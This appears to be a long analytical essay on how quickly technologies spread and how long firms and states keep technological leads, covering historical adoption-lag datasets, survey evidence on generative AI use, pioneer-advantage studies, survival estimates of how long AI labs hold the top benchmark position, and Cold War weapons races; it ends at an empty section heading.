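Researchers at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, added six technologies with data up to 2023: electric cars, solar power, wind power, and the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) reports an average adoption lag of 41 years across all 31 technologies, compared with 7 years for 3G and 2 years for 4G.

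Censoring probably affects these figures too. If Fink and colleagues kept the rule requiring more than ten yearly figures, a country's records had to begin by 2013, so the longest lag they could observe was 12 years for 3G and 4 years for 4G. In their results, the lags that cover 99 percent of countries are also 12 and 4 years.

The invention dates also mark different kinds of events. Fink and colleagues date the mobile networks from commercial launch, but electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and solar power from a laboratory cell of 1954. This gives electric cars and solar power average lags of 37 and 56 years, much of which passed before there was a product many people would buy. Mensch's critics raised the same problem about the zip fastener.

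WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) draws on this study to report that the gap in intensity of use is now narrowing after widening for a long time. The evidence is weak, because the reversal after 1990 rests on the three mobile networks. For 4G, Fink and colleagues put developing economies at 135 percent of the level in advanced economies, but the data count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it. For cellphones and the internet, where the data count users, the same calculation gives 43 and 44 percent, so poor countries may have caught up in coverage but not in use.

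Gregory Nemet and colleagues compiled the Historical Adoption of Technology (HATCH) dataset to judge how quickly methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air could expand. It records how fast earlier technologies grew. These growth rates complement CHAT's adoption lags, because a technology can be little used for decades and then expand very quickly.

Other collections go back much further but record only whether a technology was present, not how many people used it. One covers 24 technologies in the year 1500, including some for farming, transport and war. Comin and Mestieri report average scores of 0.87 for Europe and 0.32 for Africa, where 1 means a territory had all 24. That is a large gap for a time when incomes differed relatively little.

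### Technologies and countries that nobody counted

Statistical offices rarely count a technology until many people use it, so CHAT leaves out most failures, along with technologies that never spread beyond a few places. Comin and Mestieri narrowed the list further to major technologies with good data in both rich and poor countries. An average lag of 42 or 45 years describes technologies that succeeded internationally, and doesn't measure how likely a new technology is to do so.

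Even for successful technologies, the average lag leaves out countries that have not adopted yet, so it tends to be too short. The data also cover fewer technologies in countries where delays tend to be longer. In Fink and colleagues' sample, the average advanced economy has data on about 30 of the 31 technologies, and the average African country has data on 12.

Old technologies raise the opposite problem, because their use eventually falls. The model describes how a technology spreads, so researchers must decide where to stop the series. Comin and Hobijn suggest three cut-offs: the invention of the replacement, the point at which differences between countries stabilize, or each country's own peak. Stopping the telegraph series at the invention of the telephone would delete years in which poorer countries were still building telegraph lines. Comin and Mestieri tried ending each series once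 use in the leading country had declined. This affected six of their 25 technologies and hardly changed the results.

Countries can disappear as well. In CHAT, Russia and the Soviet Union are one country because most of the territory stayed together, but Czechoslovakia and its successors are separate countries. A new state's records may begin more than a century after railways reached its territory. By then the adoption curve is nearly flat, so the adoption date is almost impossible to estimate. Definitions change too. Denmark's ship statistics left out ferries and fishing boats until 1831, so Comin and Hobijn adjusted the earlier figures to match the later ones.

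The 2003 end date matters most for the newest technologies. Many poor countries were only beginning to use the internet then, so Comin and Mestieri's estimate of its long-run intensity of use depends heavily on assuming that its curve would flatten in the same way everywhere. Researchers could test both the six-year average lag and the apparent gap in use with longer records of internet users that include countries that came online after 1993.

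## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

Comin and Hobijn's records stop in 2003, so researchers comparing AI with older technologies use household statistics and new surveys. Many conclude that no technology has spread faster. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* lists "fastest adoption in history" among its findings. The polling firm Verasight estimates in *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* that AI is spreading about twice as fast as television did in the 1950s. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different conclusion from some of the same evidence. They argue that many people have tried AI but use it for few of their working hours, and that organisations change slowly.

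### ChatGPT and the household curves

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* starts from a graph of the share of US households that had various technologies, mostly consumer electronics. Electricity took around four decades to go from nothing to 70 percent of households, and the telephone took about six. Newer technologies took less time. Epoch AI's fitted line falls from about 40 years for a technology introduced in 1900 to about 17 years for one introduced in 2000.

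The trends predict that a technology released in 2022, as ChatGPT was, would take about 8 years to reach 10 percent of households and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. Epoch AI estimates that 10 percent of Americans used ChatGPT every week after just under two years, and 30 percent about six months later. The time to reach 10 percent had not clearly shortened over the twentieth century, so ChatGPT's fast early adoption departed from the earlier pattern.

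The American figures are rough because Epoch AI estimated them by multiplying ChatGPT's reported worldwide users by the American share of visits to ChatGPT's website. This gives too high a number if Americans visit more often than other users. The comparison also counts people for AI but households for the telephone. This probably makes AI's spread look slower than it was, because a household counts as having a telephone as soon as one member gets one. If 10 percent of adults use ChatGPT and they are spread randomly across households, 19 percent of two-adult households contain a user.

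Epoch AI kept only technologies that reached 70 percent of households before the data ended in 2005. A product introduced in 1990 qualified only if it reached that level within 15 years, so all the recent products in the sample spread quickly. If anything, this makes the predicted times for 2022 too short, and ChatGPT still spread much faster than predicted.

### Surveys that match the personal computer

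The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming used a survey to measure adoption in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). According to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they surveyed over 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, using methods that mirror the government's Current Population Survey. They asked people with jobs whether they used generative AI at work and, separately, whether they used it outside work. Anyone who answered yes to either question counted as a user, however rarely they used it.

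The Harvard Gazette (2024) puts generative AI use at nearly 40 percent, compared with 20 percent for the internet after two years and 20 percent for the personal computer after three, the earliest point the researchers could measure. Bick and colleagues later raised their estimate for late 2024 to 45 percent. Their running series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), reached 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

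At work, though, AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer. AI's lead over the computer therefore comes from use outside work, and economic forecasts should give more weight to the workplace comparison.

### When the clock starts

Bick and colleagues count from each technology's first mass-market product. They start at ChatGPT's release for AI and in the mid-1990s for the internet. Comin and Hobijn date the internet's invention to 1983, and counting from then would add about a decade to its adoption time. A consistent comparison would also count AI from its invention, but that date is hard to establish. ChatGPT relies on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

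| Starting point | Years until 10 percent of Americans used ChatGPT weekly | Years until 30 percent did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Household trend, for comparison | 8 | 10.5 |

AI is still ahead of the trend if its spread is measured from 2017, though only barely at the 10 percent mark. Counting from the earliest language models could stretch the time to several decades, but Epoch AI thinks this would be unreasonable because models before about 2020 were much less useful. An earlier start can also make AI look more widespread, since Google reportedly used transformers in its search engine, which billions of people use, before ChatGPT came out. The choice of starting year can therefore reduce AI's lead from very large to modest, but only an extreme choice would make its spread look slow.

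### Many users, few hours

The choice of threshold matters more. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but note that they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. They estimate the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, assuming that AI makes an hour of work 25 percent more productive.

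Newer figures are higher, but the gap between users and hours remains. In the table, the figures for employees come from an August 2026 poll in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which draws a random sample from a panel that Gallup also recruits at random. The other figures come from Bick and colleagues' survey for the second quarter of 2026, some of them by way of The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

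| Threshold | Percent |
|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 61.8 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53 |
| Workers aged 18 to 64 who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week | 32 |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | 16 |
| Work hours in which workers had help from generative AI | 6.3 |
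| Work hours that workers say it saved | 2.2 |

Figures for AI use range from 2 to 62 percent depending on the threshold for use, so people can choose one that makes AI look marginal or widespread. But use has grown proportionally faster at the higher thresholds. Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*, gives Gallup's figures for August 2025, when 45 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a year, 23 percent at least a few times a week and 10 percent daily. Over the following year, the first group grew by 18 percent and the daily users by 60 percent, which makes it unlikely that people are only trying AI out.

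The share of work hours with help from AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in the spring of 2026. It will reach half of all work hours around 2056 if it keeps gaining the same number of points each year, or in 2033 if it keeps growing by the same percentage. A spreading technology often grows by a steady percentage at first, but a year and a half of data can't show how long that will last. So these figures fit both the decades-long change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect and a much quicker one.

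The low share of hours also doesn't show that AI is spreading slowly, because Narayanan and Kapoor give no matching figure for computers in the mid-1980s. AI doesn't look slow beside electric motors, though the comparison is loose because it sets hours against capacity. About 16 years after their first use in a factory, motors supplied at most a fifth of the capacity for driving machinery, while AI has reached 6 percent of hours in under four years.

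The estimate of time saved also has problems. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), Bick and colleagues ask people who used AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. The highest answer is "more than 4", which groups someone who saved five hours with someone who saved twenty. In *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that the 9 percent of workers who report saving eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. The average therefore depends heavily on how well a survey measures the largest savings. Both surveys also rely on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI.

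Hours are also becoming a worse measure of AI use. If a programmer gives an AI agent a task in the evening and checks the result in the morning, the agent's overnight work adds nothing to the programmer's hours. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, requests to add code that involved AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. The number of requests doesn't show how useful the code was, but a survey of working hours would miss most of this growth.

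### How slowly organisations change

Measured adoption also depends on whether surveys count firms or people. TechInformed summarises a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys from around the end of 2025. About 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The 18 and 78 percent figures can both be right, because a café with four employees and a bank with 50,000 each count as one firm. But the surveys also worded their questions differently and asked different people, so firm size may explain only part of the gap.

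Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish early adoption, when individuals pick up a tool, from adaptation, when organisations rebuild their work around it. Most of the surveys measure early adoption, but the evidence on adaptation mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In May 2026, 65 percent of employees at organisations with AI told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. By August, 26 percent of all employees said their employer had communicated a clear plan for AI. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate.

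Senior executives don't expect a rush to adopt AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports on a mid-2026 survey of executives in seven countries. On balance, only 4 percent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years, though the executives may not foresee what AI will be able to do by then. The lab also notes that two surveys show use of generative AI at work rising, while a third shows it falling.

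Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI, and that people who do very similar work differ a lot in whether they use it. If one accountant finds AI useful and another with the same duties doesn't use it, something other than AI's abilities is probably holding the second one back. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it also means use could grow a great deal without better models.

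### Phones and networks that were already there

A family that wanted electricity in 1900 had to wait for a company to run wires down the street and then pay to have the house wired. In 2022 most Americans could open ChatGPT for free on a device they already owned. Epoch AI thinks better infrastructure is probably part of why technologies in general now spread faster.

One way to allow for this is to compare ChatGPT with other apps, which had the same advantage. It reached 100 million users in about two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. The most plausible examples Epoch AI found of apps that spread faster are the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads. So AI is near the top of this reference class too, but Pokémon Go and Threads show that an app can spread very quickly without changing the economy.

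Whether the comparison with electricity is fair depends on its purpose. It doesn't reliably show which technology people found more useful, because many families who wanted electricity couldn't get it. But existing networks are a large part of the reason to expect AI to reach people soon, so removing their effect would make a forecast of its spread worse.

People can use AI through computers and internet connections they already have, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to change its records, its staffing and its rules about who is responsible for mistakes. This may be why AI spread faster than the personal computer overall but only as fast at work. In the 1980s, an employer had to buy an expensive machine for each user. AI costs little or nothing to try, so its similar pace at work suggests that obstacles other than price matter there.

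### Early arrival and unequal use across countries

Comin and Mestieri found that, for earlier technologies, the gap in arrival times between Western and other countries shrank while the gap in intensity of use grew. AI has continued the first trend, because OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of the world at once and most countries had almost no adoption lag.

The evidence on use is harder to interpret. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period. It uses anonymised activity data from its own platforms and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. The latest figures come from *微软报告* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix News).

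| Period | Global North, percent | Global South, percent | Gap, points | South as a percentage of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 57 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 57 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 56 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 56 |

Microsoft describes the divide in AI use as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the gap in points widens automatically when two unequal groups grow at the same percentage rate. Comin and Mestieri's finding was about the proportional gap, and by that measure AI use started out unequal and has barely changed in a year.

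Much of the gap seems to come from the infrastructure that rich countries already had. About 90 percent of people in the Global North use the internet, compared with 66 percent in the Global South. Dividing the early 2026 figures for AI use by these shares suggests that 31 percent of internet users in the North used AI and 23 percent in the South, which raises the South's rate from 56 to 77 percent of the North's. This result partly reflects the method, because Microsoft uses internet access to calculate its estimates.

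Estimates of AI use are least reliable for the countries that matter most to this question. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft lacks enough data for many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa and assigns them the regional average. Even for the United States, Microsoft's figure of 33 percent is about half of what Bick and colleagues found in the same quarter. Microsoft counts only selected websites and apps, and people may also overstate their AI use in surveys.

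Microsoft's figures also count a person who asks one question the same as one who works with AI all day. A measure closer to intensity comes from Anthropic's *Economic Index*, which since September 2025 has compared use of its AI, Claude, across more than 150 countries:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of the world's working-age population

A country with 1 percent of the world's working-age people and 3 percent of Claude use scores 3 on the index. The index rises strongly with income, so AI seems to repeat the old pattern of richer countries using a technology more intensively. But Claude is one product, and coding made up 36 percent of its use, which favours countries with many programmers. The index also can't show that AI is making countries more unequal. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objects to a newspaper headline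 that drew this conclusion from Anthropic's January 2026 report.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured how many years each country was behind the United States in using earlier technologies. AI departs from that record, with twenty economies ahead of the United States on Microsoft's figures. Over 70 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates use AI, as do 64 percent in Singapore, so a technology can be used more widely outside the country that developed it.

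When developers improve how models handle a country's language, AI can also become more useful there without anyone in the country building anything. In South Korea the share of people using AI rose from about 26 percent in early 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later. Microsoft credits part of this rise to GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models. Microsoft had previously found that countries such as Laos and Malawi, where most people speak languages with little text for training AI, used AI less even after it adjusted for income and internet access. Yet between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 31 percent in Laos, compared with 20 percent in the Global North.

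## How long firms keep a technological lead

A technology can spread quickly without giving the firm that first sold it a lasting lead. Forecasts in which one AI company gets far ahead of its rivals depend on how long its lead would last, and older research on "pioneers" suggested that leads last a long time. In the largest database, Profit Impact of Market Strategy (PIMS), pioneers had an average market share of about 29 percent, and almost half of them led their markets. But Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, point out that PIMS relied on managers of existing businesses to say whether theirs had been "one of the pioneers". This excluded businesses that had failed, and 52 percent of the surviving ones said yes, including direct competitors.

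### Counting the pioneers that died

Golder and Tellis reconstructed the histories of 50 product categories from about 450 articles and 125 books, looking for accounts written when the products were new. Articles from the 1960s, for example, describe Howard Johnson's as a "pioneer in restaurant franchising" that ran the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants. Today most people would guess that the pioneer was McDonald's.

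They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a category, and counted it as a failure when sales under its original brand name ended. Their main results cover 36 categories, because the other 14, such as soap and flour, are mostly too old for anyone to identify the first seller.

| | Older databases | Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers that failed | left out | 47 percent |
| Average market share of surviving pioneers | about 30 percent | 19 percent |
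| Average market share of all pioneers | unknown | 10 percent |
| Pioneers that still led their market | almost half | 11 percent |

Pioneers that failed have a market share of zero, so including them lowers the average share from 19 to 10 percent. That drop accounts for about half of the gap between the older, higher estimate and the new 10 percent figure. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to surveys that mistook later winners for pioneers.

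Golder and Tellis did not choose their categories at random, but their selection mostly favoured pioneers. Twelve categories came from a magazine's list of brands that had led their markets in 1923, most of which still led in 1983. Seven had famous pioneers, though two of those pioneers had failed anyway. The study also left out products that never caught on, whose pioneers presumably did worse. Pioneers failed in 12 of 18 categories of durable goods, against 5 of the other 18, which Golder and Tellis attributed to faster technological change.

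The 47 percent failure rate for pioneers is hard to interpret without the rate for firms that entered later. Golder and Tellis give one only for "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. These entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, and only 8 percent failed. But a firm gets that label only after it has beaten its competitors, so the 8 percent doesn't show that entering late is safer. They also cite a study of Iowa newspapers, which is a better comparison because it covers first and second entrants in both successful and failed markets. The first newspaper outlived the second in markets that succeeded, but the two lasted equally long across all markets.

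The results also depend on how broadly a researcher defines a market. Golder and Tellis treat 3M as the pioneer of copiers because it sold a copying machine in 1950, and they treat Xerox as a late entrant. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier. Counting Xerox as the pioneer would raise the share of pioneers that still led from 4 in 36 to 5 in 36, or 14 percent. Golder and Tellis have good reason to use the broader definition, because every leader would count as a pioneer if markets were defined narrowly enough.

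### How soon competitors learn and enter

In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long the pioneers of 46 major product innovations had the market to themselves before a competitor entered. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute the fall largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, with market growth also contributing.

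The 46 innovations are spread over a century, so each period has only a few, and one long monopoly could raise an early average by several years. But a single monopoly could hardly explain a tenfold fall in the average.

Mansfield studied the spread of knowledge directly in 1985, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Copying took longer, and in earlier work that Lieberman and Montgomery summarise, Mansfield found that imitators had duplicated 60 percent of patented innovations within four years, at about 65 percent of the original cost. Citations are a slower measure of the same spread, because a rival can know about an idea long before citing it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that the most common delay before one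 firm's work appears in another's citations averages 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

### One computer, three leads

These studies report such different durations partly because they define a lead differently. Remington Rand sold the first commercial mainframe computer in 1951. IBM made its first sale in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955. Remington Rand was therefore the sole supplier for two years and had the largest share for at most four. If a lead means having been first to market, it is permanent and has no duration to measure.

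| What the leader has | Typical duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that rivals lack | about 1 year | Mansfield |
| The whole market | 3.4 years, for 1967–86 | Agarwal and Gort |
| The largest market share | 5 years (median), 12 years (mean) | Golder and Tellis |
| Higher profits than followers | 12 to 14 years | Boulding and Christen |

The market share figures cover the 16 categories that began after the Second World War. The profit figures come from a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen. That study used the PIMS data, so its figures leave out pioneers that went out of business. After 12 to 14 years, followers were more profitable than pioneers on average.

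Someone who predicts that an AI company will keep its lead for five years could mean different things by "lead", such as having the best model or the most customers. A company could stop having the best model within weeks and still have the most customers years later.

### Leads that have not ended

Some leads have not ended when a researcher stops collecting data, so they are censored, like the unfinished waits for technological jumps. Suppose six firms have each held a lead. Three leads ended after 2, 3 and 6 years, and the other three have lasted 4, 10 and 12 years so far.

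The leads that have ended lasted a median of 3 years. This figure is too low because it leaves out the two longest leads, which have lasted long enough to be still running. Counting all six leads at their current length gives a median of 5 years, which is still too low if the current leaders stay ahead.

The Kaplan–Meier method uses each lead for as long as anyone has observed it. Each time a lead ends, the researcher calculates what share of the leads that had lasted that long survived, then multiplies these shares together:

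S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every ending up to time t

Here *n* is the number of leads that had lasted long enough to be at risk, and *d* is the number that ended at that point.

| Years | Leads at risk | Leads that ended | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83 percent |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 83 × 4/5 = 67 percent |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 67 × 2/3 = 44 percent |

The 4-year lead counts as at risk in years 2 and 3, then leaves the calculation without counting as an ending. The estimated share of leads surviving first falls below half at 6 years, so the median is 6 years, twice the figure from finished leads alone.

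The method assumes that leads still running have the same prospects as others of the same age. The answer is also fragile because it rests on six cases. If the chance of losing a lead were the same every year, three leads ending in a combined 37 years would imply a median lead of about 8.5 years.

Censoring barely affects Golder and Tellis's median lead of 5 years, because only one of the 16 post-war pioneers, RCA in colour television, still led its market. Their mean of 12 years is probably a little low, because RCA's long lead had not ended.

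### Changes at the top among AI labs

Epoch AI's general index makes it possible to time leads in AI performance. Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, combined with the models' release dates, give these leads:

| Lab with the top model | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
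| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | still leading on 1 September | 84 so far |

The top lab changed five times between the start of 2025 and 1 September 2026. Of the five leads that began in that period, four had ended by that date, and they lasted a median of about 100 days. The Kaplan–Meier median, which also accounts for the lead that had not ended, is 180 days.

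That estimate soon fell. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the top spot with a score of 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 23 October it was sharing first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's lead had therefore lasted at most 136 days. It is the median of the five leads, so the median is now 136 days or less. In November the top two models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which Hong (2026) tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

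Single models stay on top for much less time. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of top model since February 2024 and a median stay of about seven weeks. That count includes changes where a lab beat its own model, as OpenAI did with six of the eleven models that set a record between January 2025 and September 2026. An intermediate measure is the time a rival lab took to match each record, which has a Kaplan–Meier median of 103 days (about 15 weeks) for those eleven models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, went unmatched for almost a year.

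The time rivals take to catch up has shrunk more than the gap in ability it represents. The typical delay has fallen by some 70 percent, from a year for GPT-4 to 15 weeks now. But the index rose 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen 14 points a year since, so the delay represented about 6 points then and represents about 4 now, a fall of only about a third.

Many of the changes of leader are within the index's margin of error. In September, Fable 5 scored 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with 90 percent intervals about six points wide. An earlier version of the scores, published by Epoch AI, had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, in which case the lead would not have changed in June. Globaia, using later Epoch AI data, counts 12 changes of leader between labs since GPT-4. The September scores give nine, and revisions may explain some of the difference.

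The leader also depends on the test. When GPT-6 Astra took first place overall, it led in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 was three points ahead in software engineering. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and finance. The tests in an index can also change. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that the best models had mastered and added tests of office work and long documents, so its rankings from before and after that month use different measures.

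### Copying, computing power and unreleased models

The business studies suggest several reasons why AI leads might be short. Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, researchers publish, and competitors can study a product once it is on sale. Lieberman and Montgomery add that rivals can easily overtake a pioneer when products improve rapidly and customers mostly agree on which is better. That describes AI models well, at least for customers who can easily switch between them.

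But copying can't be the whole explanation. Google's lead in spring 2025 lasted 16 days, and no lab could have studied Google's new model and built a better one in that time. OpenAI's o3, which ended the lead, has a publication date of December 2024 in Epoch AI's records, more than three months before Google's model came out. The labs were working on similar systems in parallel. If o3 was already as good in December as on release, OpenAI never lost its lead that spring and held it for 14 months in all.

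Release dates can make leads look shorter than they are, and they can also hide a new leader. For example, Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview before its public release (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). An index of public models can't show how far ahead a lab is with models it keeps private, and a lab that uses its best model mainly for its own research has less reason to release it.

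Computing power could make leads last longer, because chips and electricity are scarce and a lab that secures them early leaves less for others. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year. But spending protects a lead only if rivals can't keep up, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all stayed near the top. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* bases its forecast of the leading lab on computing power, models, data, talent and the automation of research.

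The automation of research is the strongest reason to doubt that past leads are a good guide to AI. Samsung's memory chip business is a partial precedent. Samsung earned high profits at the start of each chip generation, when it had little competition, and spent them on being first with the next generation. An AI lab could similarly use its best model to build a better one.

Whether using AI to speed up research lengthens a lab's lead depends on whether its rivals can do the same. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and AI doubles the speed of its research. If the rival doesn't speed up, the leader will be 15 months ahead after a year, measured at the rival's pace. If both labs double their speed, the rival will need only a month and a half to reach the leader's present level.

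So far the public scores look more like the second case. In October, when Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. If one lab's research had sped up far more than the others', rivals should start taking longer to match its record-setting models, unless the lab stopped releasing its best ones.

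## How long states keep a technological lead

Governments can protect a technological lead in ways that firms cannot, for example by classifying research or banning exports. But the two most familiar national leads lasted very different lengths of time. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union was the only country with a satellite for just under four months after it launched Sputnik in October 1957. Someone who compares AI to one of these events is also assuming how long the leading country will stay ahead.

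### Two lists of races

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of advanced AI, has a table of strategically important technology races. The table covers nuclear weapons, rockets and spaceflight. Michael Horowitz chose the cases in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) to test a theory that military innovations spread more slowly if they require a lot of money or big changes in how armed forces are organised. Three are battleship fleets, aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons. The fourth, suicide bombing, spread among armed groups rather than states.

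The lags below run from the first country's test, flight or entry into service to the second country's.

| Technology | List | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship in service | Horowitz | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 2.8 years |
| Full-deck aircraft carrier in service | Horowitz | Britain, 1918 | United States, 1922 | 3.5 years |
| Nuclear test | both | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4.1 years |
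| Fusion bomb test | Bostrom | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Bostrom | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile test | Bostrom | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 15 months |
| Person in space | Bostrom | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 23 days |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads in service | Bostrom | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | about 5 years |

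The median lag for Bostrom's six technologies is about a year, but it depends on what counts as catching up. The one-year figure counts the Soviet bomb of 1953, which got only a minority of its energy from fusion, and the first American spaceflight, which did not reach orbit. Requiring a two-stage fusion bomb (1955) and an orbital flight (1962) instead raises the median to just over two years. The lag also depends on the rival. China reached the same six milestones between 13 and about 45 years after the first country, with a median of about 21 years.

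Bostrom's list is biased toward short lags because it includes only races, in which a rival is trying to win. All six lags come from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and spies helped the Soviets build their first bomb. The list leaves out crewed Moon landings, where the American lead has lasted 57 years so far, and stealth aircraft, where it lasted about 29 years until Russia flew one in 2010. Adding these two would raise the median from one year to almost three. The Moon landings also show that a long lead can have little to do with how hard a technology is to copy, since no country made a serious attempt for decades after the Soviet Union gave up in the 1970s.

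Neither list is a full population. To build one, a researcher would need a rule for which technologies count as strategic, the date each state acquired each technology, and a record of the states that tried and failed. Brian Crisher and Mark Souva's yearly data on countries' warships from 1865 to 2011 could be a starting point for naval technologies. Horowitz's book includes a survival model of the spread of nuclear weapons, a method that can also use data on states that have not acquired them. Nine states are thought to have acquired them 4 to 61 years after the United States, and the rest never have. The lists can show that a determined great power has often caught up within five years, but they are too incomplete to show how long a typical lead lasts.

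### From a first flight to a war

Most of these lags end when a rival first demonstrates a technology. Deploying it at scale can take much longer. The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States, but by the usual estimates it reached 1,000 warheads about six years after the United States and 10,000 about ten years after.

Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, allow a comparison of demonstration, deployment and use. China's J-20 fighter first flew in 2011 and entered service in 2017, and it has no publicly known combat record. Its lag depends on which American aircraft it is compared with:

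| Step | Years behind the F-117 | Years behind the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| First flight, including prototypes | 30 | 20 |
| Entry into service | 33 | 11 |
| First combat | 37 so far | 12 so far |

Compared with the F-117, a ground-attack aircraft, the lag grows at every step. But the F-22 is the closer equivalent because it is also a fighter, and here the lag almost halves between first flight and service. In general,

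later lag = earlier lag + (rival's time between the steps − leader's time between the steps)

The United States took 15 years to get from a prototype of the F-22 to a working aircraft, and China took 6 years with the J-20. China's lag therefore fell from 20 years at the prototype stage to 20 + (6 − 15) = 11 years at the working aircraft. A lag grows between two stages only if the rival takes longer than the leader did to move between them. The last row also depends on opportunity, because a country at peace cannot show how well it would use a weapon.

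The lead can pass from one state to another between a technology's first test and its deployment. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile first, but by the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the United States had several times as many in service.

### Are modern weapons harder to copy?

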